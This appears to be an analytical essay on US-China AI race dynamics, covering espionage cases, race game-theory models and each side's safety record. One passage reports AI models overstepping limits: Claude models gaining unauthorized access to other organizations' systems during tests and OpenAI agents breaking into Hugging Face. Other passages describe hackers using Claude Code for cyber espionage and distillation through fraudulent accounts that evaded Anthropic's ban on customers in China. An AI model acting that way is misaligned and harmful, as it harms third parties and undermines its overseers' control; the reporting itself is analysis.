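Governments announce AI plans and data centers knowing that foreigners are watching, so an analyst can always suspect that some of what they announce is for show. A secret operation seems more credible because it was not meant to be seen. A state that spends money and skilled people on breaking into a rival's laboratories must also care a great deal about what is inside.

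That is usually true, but it leaves open why the state cares. A government that hopes to dominate the world with AI would spy on the leading labs, and so would one that fears being left behind. Even CNAS, which doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance, wants Washington to be ready to steal it. Suppose a government with a crash AGI program would spy on its rival's labs 95% of the time and a government without one 80% of the time, since great powers spy on most things that matter to them. An analyst who initially puts the chance of a crash program at 10% should raise it to only about 12% after catching a spy.

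Spying can also reassure a government, as Rainer Rupp's reports from NATO headquarters may have done in 1983. In the worked example, a spy in the rival's best laboratory might warn a state early enough for it to start late and receive a payoff of 1 instead of 0, which raises its threshold for racing from a third to a half. If the warning came early enough that the state lost nothing by waiting, its payoff would be 2, and it could hold back unless it was certain that its rival would race. Arresting the spy protects the laboratory but gives the spy's government less reason to wait.

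Spies who only copy designs don't reassure their government about a rival's intentions, since a chip blueprint doesn't show what the rival plans to do with the chips. But the victim of a break-in often can't tell whether the intruder wanted designs or evidence of its intentions.

### The engineer at Google

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says he copied more than 2,000 confidential pages to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China, Zhisuan, and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer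 by copying and modifying Google's technology. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors also said he had an intern use his Google badge to make it look as if he was in the office when he was in China.

An FBI official announced that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government." Within days, FDD, a Washington think tank, repeated the claim in its brief *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026).

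Judge Vince Chhabria had already ruled that the economic espionage law doesn't require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors had to prove only that Ding knew or intended that his theft would benefit the Chinese government. So even if all 14 convictions had stood, they would not have shown that Beijing directed him.

In August Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved even that much. Their best evidence was Ding's application to a government talent program in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level," but he applied in late 2023, months after he had copied the files. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria as finding no indication that any of Ding's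 colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give officials the secrets. By autumn 2023 he had merely developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government."

The theft convictions stood, and Ding was sentenced to a day less than 12 months in prison (NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal. For now, the courts have established that an engineer stole from his employer while trying to get rich in China. This is good evidence that American labs are vulnerable to theft but weak evidence of a Chinese government plan. Still, a government that offers money to engineers who bring their expertise home gives some of them a reason to steal, and it can benefit from thefts it did not order.

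Analysts who raised their estimate of Chinese state theft after the January verdict should have lowered it in August. But American policy kept getting tougher. On October 19 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the startup investor MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. The department said Ding had claimed he could replicate Google's "super intelligence infrastructure technology", according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). This wording probably reflects the administration's new name for AI more than the stolen files, which described infrastructure for training large models.

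The sanctions did have a legal basis, since they required only a finding of trade secret theft, which the court had upheld. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies ever investing in Zhisuan. China's commerce ministry said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets and threatened unspecified "necessary measures." An official in Beijing could easily conclude that Washington punishes Chinese firms regardless of what its courts decide. Chhabria had said in 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought the case if it had involved another country (Law360's *USA v. Ding*).

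### The hackers who used Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to attack roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people had built the system that directed Claude, which he called the hardest part.

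The public has to take the Chinese government's role largely on trust. Klein said he couldn't disclose all the evidence, but that the hackers' infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and that their targets matched what the Ministry of State Security would have wanted. The hackers also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. This schedule suggests they had office jobs in China, but a private contractor's staff would keep it too.

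Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no "indicators of compromise," which are traces such as the attackers' tools or the addresses of their computers. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that investigators usually publish these traces so that other victims can recognize the same intruders. Anthropic says it shared them privately. Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said he wasn't familiar with the report but objected to "accusations made without evidence" (The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025)).

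Anthropic could see how the hackers used Claude, which outsiders couldn't, so its claim about who sent them deserves some weight. But even if that claim is right, the campaign isn't much evidence about China's AGI plans. The hackers used AI as a tool, and Anthropic didn't report that they were after AI research. An official who sees only the words "Chinese AI espionage" in a headline may well assume they were stealing AI.

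Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose Claude, a closely watched American model, over one of their own. She concluded that they wanted to be seen, perhaps to show Washington what they could do. If she is right, the hack's secrecy doesn't make it more trustworthy than a public statement. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better at the job than the alternatives.

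### Copying by asking questions

Chinese labs also seem to have had a high opinion of Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, so they could train their own models on its answers. This technique, called distillation, does not require breaking into a laboratory, and labs ordinarily use it on their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic objected that the three companies had broken its terms of service and evaded its ban on customers in China.

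Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through IP addresses and request metadata, which led to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* was published. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000, under 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, whose R1 model had shocked the US in 2025. Some of DeepSeek's requests may still have been unusually valuable, because they asked Claude to write out its reasoning step by step.

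Anthropic also argued that people had wrongly taken China's rapid progress as a sign that export controls were failing, when that progress depended "in significant part" on American models. Anthropic supports those controls and competes with the labs it accused. Its figures may still be right, but its estimate of how much the copying mattered is less certain than its count of the exchanges.

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA made a broader accusation, naming six Chinese companies and describing distillation as the core of how they build models. Mao Ning of China's foreign ministry called this "unfounded accusations and smears." The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that she didn't answer any of the specific allegations. It adds that distillation isn't obviously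 illegal, and that American labs also face lawsuits for training on unlicensed material.

The case for large-scale copying is fairly strong, but the accusations are against companies and don't establish that Beijing ordered it. Distillation, or training on a rival's answers, is also mainly a way to catch up. A lab probably doesn't expect to pass its rival by that method alone, so distillation fits the strategy of following quickly at least as well as a bid to reach AGI first.

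### China's accusations against American spies

Chinese officials say that American intelligence agencies are the worse offenders. In March 2025, a reporter asked Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian about an American indictment of 12 Chinese nationals, two of them officials, for hacking that included a breach of the US Treasury. Lin replied that a Chinese cybersecurity agency had recently disclosed two American intelligence attacks on Chinese high-tech companies, and he called the United States the world's leading "hacking empire" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on U.S. Indictment on 12 Chinese Nationals*, 2025).

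Lin explicitly alleged state direction, which was absent from the American accusations about distillation. But neither a ministry's statement nor an indictment is proof. Outsiders can't easily check either side's claims, and each side already believes the worst claims about the other.

China's denials don't help much in judging whether such accusations are true. An American press report said that Chinese officials had privately indicated that China was behind cyberattacks on American infrastructure, and that the attacks were a response to US military support for Taiwan. In April 2025 Lin called the story "complete disinformation" in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. Media's Distorted and False Report* (2025). A government would say this whether the story was true or false, so the denial is little evidence either way. If the story was true, China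 wanted the Americans to know about the attacks and used them as a warning.

### Locks that look like a secret project

A lab that expects theft will tighten its security. Anthropic refuses to sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In response to the distillation campaigns, it made some kinds of account harder to open and began developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models. It also shares technical evidence with other labs, cloud companies and the authorities. These precautions are sensible for a business, but to an analyst in Beijing they could also look like the start of a national AI project, because leading American labs are shutting out Chinese users and exchanging intelligence with one another and their government.

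Other precautions are just as ambiguous.

| Precaution | Defensive reason | What a rival may suspect |
|---|---|---|
| A lab removes staff born in the rival country | One of them might be a thief | The government is about to classify the work |
| A government stops its AI researchers from traveling | Foreigners might recruit, question or arrest them | They have joined a secret program |
| A lab cuts its best computers off from the internet | Hackers could steal its models | The lab has made a breakthrough |

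Vetting people by birthplace might not stop the thefts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Ding joined Google in 2019 and that prosecutors dated his first theft to three years later, when a Chinese startup was courting him. A check when Google hired him would probably have found nothing, but an alert on large uploads to personal accounts might have caught him. Removing Chinese-born engineers would also alarm Beijing more than any such alert, because some of them would return to China and talk about it.

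Travel limits are a particular problem for American analysts. CSET's watchboard team lists the "disappearance" of important researchers among its indicators. A Chinese scientist whose government won't let him attend a conference in California will seem to the other attendees to have disappeared, though he may still be working in his usual job.

The timing of a precaution can help an observer interpret it. Suppose a lab in a crash program would disconnect its best computers from the internet 80% of the time, while an ordinary lab would do so 10% of the time, or 40% if it had just been robbed. An analyst who initially sees a 10% chance of a crash program should raise that estimate to 47% after seeing the lab disconnect its computers, but only to 18% if the analyst knows about a recent robbery.

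The rival's analysts may not know about a theft, even if the thief came from their own country. Ding worked for himself, and although he had applied to a government talent program, no public evidence shows that Chinese officials knew of his thefts before the Americans charged him. A spy agency that ordered a theft might not tell the analysts who study satellite photographs of the victim's data centers. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep quiet about thefts. Publicizing a theft makes the public angrier at the rival, but it also gives the rival an innocent explanation for the victim's new security measures.

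### Racing for something a rival can steal

If theft is this common, a country that races to AGI may also be developing it for its rival. Katzke and Futerman argue that spies could copy a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and cheaply close a lead that was expensive to build. They point out that even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.

In the RAND prisoner's dilemma model, with the figures used earlier, speeding up gains a country 2 and adds a shared danger of 1, so both countries race. Now suppose there is a 60% chance that whoever comes second will steal AGI quickly enough to wipe out the winner's advantage. The expected gain from speeding up then falls to 0.8, because the advantage lasts only in the other 40% of cases. This is less than the danger, so a country that expects its rival to hold back should do the same. But trust would still have to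 be high, because each country should race if it thinks its rival is more than 20% likely to race.

The leading country could answer this argument by improving its security, but that would restore the motive to race. If security cuts the chance of theft to 20%, the gain from speeding up rises to 1.6 and both countries race again.

Katzke and Futerman doubt that security could ever be good enough. Isolating the computers and watching the staff closely would be expensive and might put off the best researchers. The project would probably also have to concentrate its work in fewer places, which would make it easier to destroy in a single attack. Spies could still bribe or blackmail staff, and some staff might give secrets away out of conviction. Even effective security could provoke a frightened rival to attack.

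The argument from theft is probably weaker than Katzke and Futerman suggest, however, because stolen AI isn't much use without hardware. Anthropic says even large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. A thief who copies a model's weights gets that model but not the experience of the people who built it, and if the leader is improving quickly, the copy soon goes out of date. In an intelligence explosion, a stolen model might do the research on its own successor, but the country with more computing power would still do that research faster.

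Theft gives the leading country some reason not to race, though less if its rival is short of chips. The basic precautions that might have caught Ding wouldn't alarm Beijing. But to keep out a state's best hackers and recruiters, a lab would need guards, isolated computers and close surveillance of its staff, which a crash program would also have.

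## How belief in a reckless rival weakens safety at home

A lab that thinks a rival is close behind has to decide how much time to spend on testing, as well as how many guards to hire. Thompson often heard the complaint that America can't slow down unless China does. This complaint usually rests on the argument that the rival will be careless, so the danger will come anyway if it wins. On this view, caution at home only changes who causes the disaster, and a country might as well be the one that wins. The argument also depends on a usually unstated assumption that caution takes long enough to lose the race.

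### Testing the argument

A lab can hurry and still test what it builds, so evidence that China won't slow down doesn't show that it will be careless. China's leaders also have reason to fear a disaster that would hurt them along with everyone else. Chinese labs' record provides some evidence of how careful they are.

The claim that the danger comes anyway treats the danger as a fixed amount. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, disputes this with a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In the model, a developer is safe as long as its AI is less capable than the most powerful system it knows how to handle. If capability and safety research both advance one step a year, a developer that starts out safe stays safe. If a race doubles the pace of capability but not of safety research, capability gains three steps on safety in three years, which can carry the developer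 past what it can handle. Faster AI progress might speed up safety research too, but it would have to double that pace as well to cancel the effect. Because each country's pace depends partly on the other's, an American decision to race can also make the Chinese project more dangerous.

Caution can lower the total risk of disaster, not just change who causes it, even if it makes a rival more likely to win. Suppose a careful United States has a 40% chance of winning and a 5% risk of disaster if it wins. If it cuts corners, it has a 60% chance of winning and a 20% risk. If a Chinese victory would also carry a 20% risk, the total risk is 14% when the United States is careful and 20% when it isn't. Cutting corners lowers the total only if a Chinese victory would carry a risk above 50%. The threshold depends on the numbers assumed, but cutting corners can reduce the total risk only if the rival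 is more dangerous than the country would itself become.

This covers only accidents. Many Americans also fear a Chinese AGI that works as intended. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) calls China's advanced AI "a serious and growing threat" to American national security. That is a separate reason to want to win, and it would be just as strong however careful Chinese labs were.

Writers disagree about how much caution slows AGI development. Rendall and colleagues think AGI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety, so those who ignore safety may build it first. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the effect on the race is "so small that even the sign is uncertain." Both may be right about different kinds of caution. Testing a model before release adds little delay, while waiting until someone knows how to control a superintelligence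 might take many years.

Experimental evidence gives the American fear some support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and Chinese labs are behind. But participants also responded to their opponent's last move. If governments behave the same way, a leader that cuts corners will lead the country behind it to do the same.

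### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how rivalry erodes safety. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

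A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. When e is 1, the team considers losing to the rival as bad as a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when the parameter µ is large, but a team can win by cutting corners when µ is small.

In an example with µ = 2 and e = 1, team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.1. How careful the teams are depends on what they know.

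If neither team knows either team's capability, both choose a safety of µ/(en), where n is the number of teams. With µ = 2, e = 1 and n = 2, this equals 1, or full safety. Lowering safety by one percentage point would raise a team's chance of winning by half a point, but it would also add one point of risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects cancel out, so neither team gains by lowering its safety. A wins by 0.5 to 0.1, with no risk.

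If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), which here is half its capability. Team A chooses 0.75 and wins, with a 25% risk of disaster.

If both know both capabilities, B sees that it is behind. It has nothing to lose by dropping all its precautions, which would give it a score of 1.1. A can match that score only by cutting its safety to 0.4, which is its lead divided by e. The risk is now 60%.

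In this example the teams were close in capability. If B's capability had been 0.3, A could have taken full precautions and still won, and knowing this would have lowered the risk from 25% to zero. The table averages the risk over all the capabilities the teams might have, with µ still at 2.

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
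| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information generally makes the race more dangerous, except when capability matters little (low µ) and enmity is low (low e). For example, with two teams and both µ and e at 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if each also knows the other's.

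The safest scenario, in which developers don't know their own capabilities, no longer applies. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues could reasonably say that AI researchers were in that position, because nobody knew how hard AI was or what would work. Labs now constantly compare their models with each other's.

False information can be much worse than either knowledge or ignorance. Suppose B's capability is really 0.3 but A's spies report 1.4. To win, A will cut its safety to 0.1 and accept a 90% risk of disaster, even though it could have won with every precaution in place.

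### When knowledge helps

In the Armstrong model, even the tiniest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 beats state 2 with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. The number m measures how decisive a lead is. A state with a lead of 0.4 wins 60% of the time if m is 1 and 98% of the time if m is 10.

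In their model, when capabilities are public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut corners heavily on safety. In their main example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, knowing each other's capabilities makes the race safer if m is below 6 and more dangerous if m is above 6. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains a state too little to justify the risk, even against a close rival.

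A race can also become more decisive as it goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work. The Americans spent heavily, worked in secret and tested a bomb, although the physicist Edward Teller and some colleagues worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

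Their other historical examples are less convincing. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages." The US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviets might have prevented this buildup by backing up their boast, because the Americans would then have known they were too far behind to compete. But proof of Soviet missile superiority seems very unlikely to have calmed Washington. South Africa's nuclear program is a better example. It had secretly built six weapons by 1990, and because rivals couldn't see the program, none raced to match it.

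Emery-Xu and colleagues also let states differ in how much they mind a disaster. They assume that democracies mind more than autocracies, partly because democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. In their model, a democracy chooses less safety against a careless autocracy than against another democracy. It would presumably do the same if it merely believed its rival was careless.

Believers in an intelligence explosion think AGI is a decisive race, while people like Yao Shunyu expect to copy any breakthrough quickly. If Yao is right, the two governments would be safer knowing more about each other, but if a lead of a few months is decisive, accurate intelligence about a close rival could be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that hype about rapid progress could itself increase the risk. That warning is still sensible, although they cited experts who thought human-level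 AI was decades away, an estimate that now looks too long.

### What this means for surveillance

Both models are about knowing how capable a rival is. Several newer models cover the case where a developer can't tell whether its rival has slowed down. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms that see a high risk of disaster would stop only if their rivals stopped. When they can't observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the other will give up first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a similar result from Fudenberg and Koh, who found that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace.

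These results differ from those of Armstrong and colleagues because they concern a different situation. Armstrong and colleagues consider sides that are certain to race, and knowing that they are close makes those sides more reckless. Here, each side would hold back as long as the other did, so each needs to see that the other is holding back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds the realistic difficulty that outsiders learn what a lab has built only when the lab releases it, so a lab could stop today and its rival might not notice for months.

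Ordinary surveillance reveals little about how careful a rival is. Satellites and chip sales show roughly how much computing power it has, and its released models show roughly how capable its AI is. None of these shows how long the rival tests a model or whether it has ever cancelled one for safety reasons. When analysts learn that the rival is close, a government that already thinks it is reckless will therefore assume the worst about its safety work. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to make labs more secretive, which would make their safety work even harder to observe.

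An intelligence agency that wanted to reduce the danger would put more effort into learning about the rival's safety practices and would take care not to exaggerate the rival's strength. KGB officers passed on alarming reports because missing an attack seemed worse than a false alarm. In the Armstrong model, an analyst who overstates a Chinese lab's progress for the same reason encourages his own country to take more risks, though he may think he is being cautious.

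### What China has done about safety

Many requirements in China's binding AI rules are political, such as limits on what chatbots can say. A company could obey these rules without ever testing whether its model would deceive users or resist being shut down.

The internet regulator's AI Safety Governance Framework deals with those dangers more directly. The regulator's warning about AI competing with humanity for control appeared in the 2025 edition. In the 2026 edition, published on September 14, the regulator said AI was getting better at acting on people's behalf, working in the physical world and deceiving. These warnings suggest that some people in Beijing take the danger seriously, but they don't show that any lab has delayed a model because of it. Chinese research institutions also formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025, as a counterpart to the government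 safety institutes in Britain and the United States. The association gives foreign researchers someone to talk to, but it has no evident power to make a company hold back a model.

In a July speech Xi called for early warning of risks and emergency response, and said AI must always remain under human control, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. In mid-November the party journal Qiushi went further, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language about existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Officials read Qiushi, so the article is better evidence of real concern than a speech at the United Nations would be. But it appeared only days before Xi met Trump, and may have been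 meant partly for foreigners. It doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

Prominent Chinese scientists disagree about whether to slow down. In February, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told People's Daily (2026) that it would be better to slow the pace slightly than to lead humanity into irreversible danger. He doubted that the usual method of training models on human feedback would work on a superintelligence. His interviewer remarked that some developed countries were developing AI at full speed. Zeng shared the worry about a blind race, but saw it as a reason for more caution and international cooperation. Gao Wen, who runs the Peng Cheng Laboratory and advises the government on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that development came first. According to TASS, he would restrict only systems that might go beyond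 their design or change their own goals.

China's AI safety practices seem weaker than its official statements. Qian told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese researchers don't have the same culture of evaluating AI's effects on society. She also thought American labs might see more dangerous behavior simply because their models are more advanced. Some engineers at the top Chinese labs consider the threat distant. In July Tang Jie promised that Z.ai would invest in "extreme safety governance," including billions of dollars to understand how AI makes decisions, but he did so while announcing two years of work on AI that improves itself.

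Some insiders admit that the rules are behind too. Fu Xiaoqiang heads the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, the think tank close to the Ministry of State Security. In a November article for the Central Party School's newspaper, he wrote that institutions were lagging behind technology and called for faster AI lawmaking (Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026)).

This evidence suggests that the Chinese government worries about AI and that Chinese labs test too little. In the example above, cutting corners was justified only if the rival was more than twice as dangerous as an American lab that had stopped being careful. The evidence doesn't suggest that Chinese labs are that dangerous, but they reveal so little about their testing that outsiders can't rule it out.

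### How the American record looks from China

By the same standards, the American record in 2026 looks bad. In the Global Times article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) describes several American disclosures. On September 1, OpenAI said its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning it could open new ways of doing severe harm. On September 9, Anthropic said it had identified four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. On September 10, a Chinese media report, translated by Cowhig, repeated warnings from three Anthropic researchers that AI might destroy humanity within the decade.

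Chen doesn't mention that OpenAI had also stopped some of its work. Axios reported in August that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in late September after further incidents. A reader who hears about the accidents but not the pauses will think American labs are more reckless than a reader who hears about both.

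Chinese commentators mostly used the incidents to argue that Washington was neglecting safety because of China. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told Chen that fear of Chinese competition was leading American policymakers to sideline safety, governance and long-term risks. American politicians were saying something similar, which lends his claim some support.

The public evidence about both countries is biased because a lab that publishes its accidents looks more reckless than one that hides them. Chinese labs have published nothing comparable to Anthropic's account of its break-ins, which may mean that they had fewer accidents, looked less hard for them or kept quiet about them. If the Global Times uses each American disclosure in its arguments, American labs will have another reason to disclose less.

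### The reaction to "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On September 12 Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier," asking the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who rarely agree with him, did so this time. But Amodei also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger" and that the United States should keep its chip controls. According to Chen, he wanted democracies to slow down only as much as they could while preserving American companies' lead over China.

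The foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun replied two days later that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance. The ministry also described American calls to slow down as part of a Cold War playbook for holding back a rival. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke thought Beijing was more immediately afraid of people using AI to tear society apart than of rogue AI.

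Beijing's reading gave China an excuse to keep going, but it wasn't unreasonable. Amodei's proposal was designed to leave China behind, and he presented that as one of its merits. He may have been sincere about the danger and also wanted to contain China. Even a Chinese official who accepted everything he said about runaway AI would have had little reason to welcome his plan.

American leaders rejected it for the opposite reason. On September 13 Trump said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress wouldn't lead in regulating AI safety. He accepted a need for guardrails but warned against losing the American edge over China. On September 26, after his summit with Xi, Trump told reporters that people who wanted brakes on AI wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China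 AI efforts* (2026)). In November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he acknowledged that the technology had "some bad elements" but opposed any global regulation that might restrain it, according to Interfax-Ukraine.

Trump's argument against slowing down is weak if the United States really is far ahead. In the Armstrong model, a team with a large lead can take full precautions, and only a team with a close rival is under pressure to skip some. Trump would have a better case if he said the lead was small. Amodei's position is more consistent because he wants to use some of the lead for safety.

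A large lead isn't always safe, however. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowers the risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Depending on how hostile the two countries are, chip controls that widen the American lead could therefore give the US more time for safety, as Amodei hopes, or make China desperate enough to use a system it doesn't understand.

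In late November, a New York Times opinion article predicted that China would eventually become alarmed by AI and clamp down on its own companies. It therefore advised patience to Americans who feared that a slowdown would hand China the lead. Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI* compared the article to fiction, boasted of China's fast, steady progress, and said that China had robust safety measures. This reply would have led American readers to conclude that China wouldn't slow down.

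### Rival firms and rival states

Brundage argues that competition leads both companies and countries to cut corners, but the evidence is much stronger for companies. In 2024 several well-known safety researchers left OpenAI and other labs, complaining that commercial launch dates were taking precedence over safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites these resignations as evidence that countries and companies drop safety to keep a rival from dominating the world. But the labs would have had commercial deadlines even if China had no AI industry. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a company can stop despite fierce competition, though they came only after serious accidents.

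An American lab's closest competitor is usually another American lab. Suppose the leading American lab has a capability of 1.5, the next American lab has 1.4 and the best Chinese lab has 1.1, with an enmity of 1 between each pair. The leader cuts its safety to 0.1 because of the second American lab. Without that lab, it could raise its safety to 0.4. The Chinese lab would put more pressure on the leader if the leader minded losing to China much more than losing to another American lab, but the domestic rivalry would still matter. In the earlier table, going from two teams to five raised the risk from 42% to 67% even when the teams knew each other's capabilities.

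A law that makes every American lab run the same tests puts none of them at a disadvantage to the others, so the main competitive objection left is that foreign labs don't have to obey it. A company that dislikes regulation therefore has good reason to talk about China. Transformer reports that the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War." Such companies may be sincere about China, but their warnings aren't independent evidence that Chinese labs are reckless.

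There is less evidence about states, and the best of it is old. In 1947 Newsweek quoted Albert Einstein as saying he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. That supports Brundage's argument, because fear of a rival helped start the project and made its risks seem acceptable. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who noted that the Manhattan Project went on taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. By then the project had its own momentum. American labs might likewise not slow down even if they learned that Chinese labs were far behind, or more careful than anyone had thought.

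## How American and Chinese claims about a race cite each other

A reader checking Alexandr Wang's advertisement about the "AI War" would quickly find other people who thought China was racing. But many of them quote one another, and some of the Chinese authors they quote were reacting to Americans.

In a citation loop, each side bases its claims about a race on the other side's claims, and repetition is mistaken for evidence. For example, an American official warns that China is racing. A Chinese colonel quotes the warning to argue that his army must hurry, and an American think tank then quotes the colonel as proof that the official was right. The quotations are accurate, but none of the three has checked what is happening inside the laboratories.

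Independent confirmation of a claim comes from someone who had a separate way of finding out and would probably have reported something else if the claim were false. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, offers a fairly good example. It cites an American estimate that Huawei will produce only about 1 to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States, and adds that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called a lack of advanced chips their main constraint. These executives know what is in their own data centers, so they don't have to rely on the American estimate. They might exaggerate the shortage to get help from Beijing, but admitting one doesn't impress investors. Their statements confirm that there is a shortage, though not how large it is.

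### Five reports and one source

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that China has a secret AGI project, then reads five reports that it does. Each report is three times as likely to appear if the project exists as if it doesn't. If the five reports are independent, the odds rise from 1:9 to 243:9, and the analyst should be 96% sure. If four of them copied the fifth, the odds rise only to 3:9, or 25%. One more independent report would raise that to 50%. Copies would add nothing, however many there were, unless their writers had checked the claim and would have dropped it if it had failed.

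An author in a loop can even convince himself. Suppose the analyst publishes his suspicion when he thinks there is a 25% chance that the project exists. A Chinese newspaper denounces him and urges Chinese labs to work harder. The newspaper would have done this whether or not the project existed, but he treats it as new evidence of the project and triples the odds again, which takes him to 50%. Another such exchange takes him to 75%.

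Careful authors also share sources. In January 2025 two Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation they had with President Biden's senior officials "came back to China." Transformer and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) both quote this. Rendall and colleagues cite what is evidently the same column as evidence that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States. All three use it reasonably, but together the three citations are evidence only of what unnamed officials told two reporters.

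### From the Third Offset to the People's Daily

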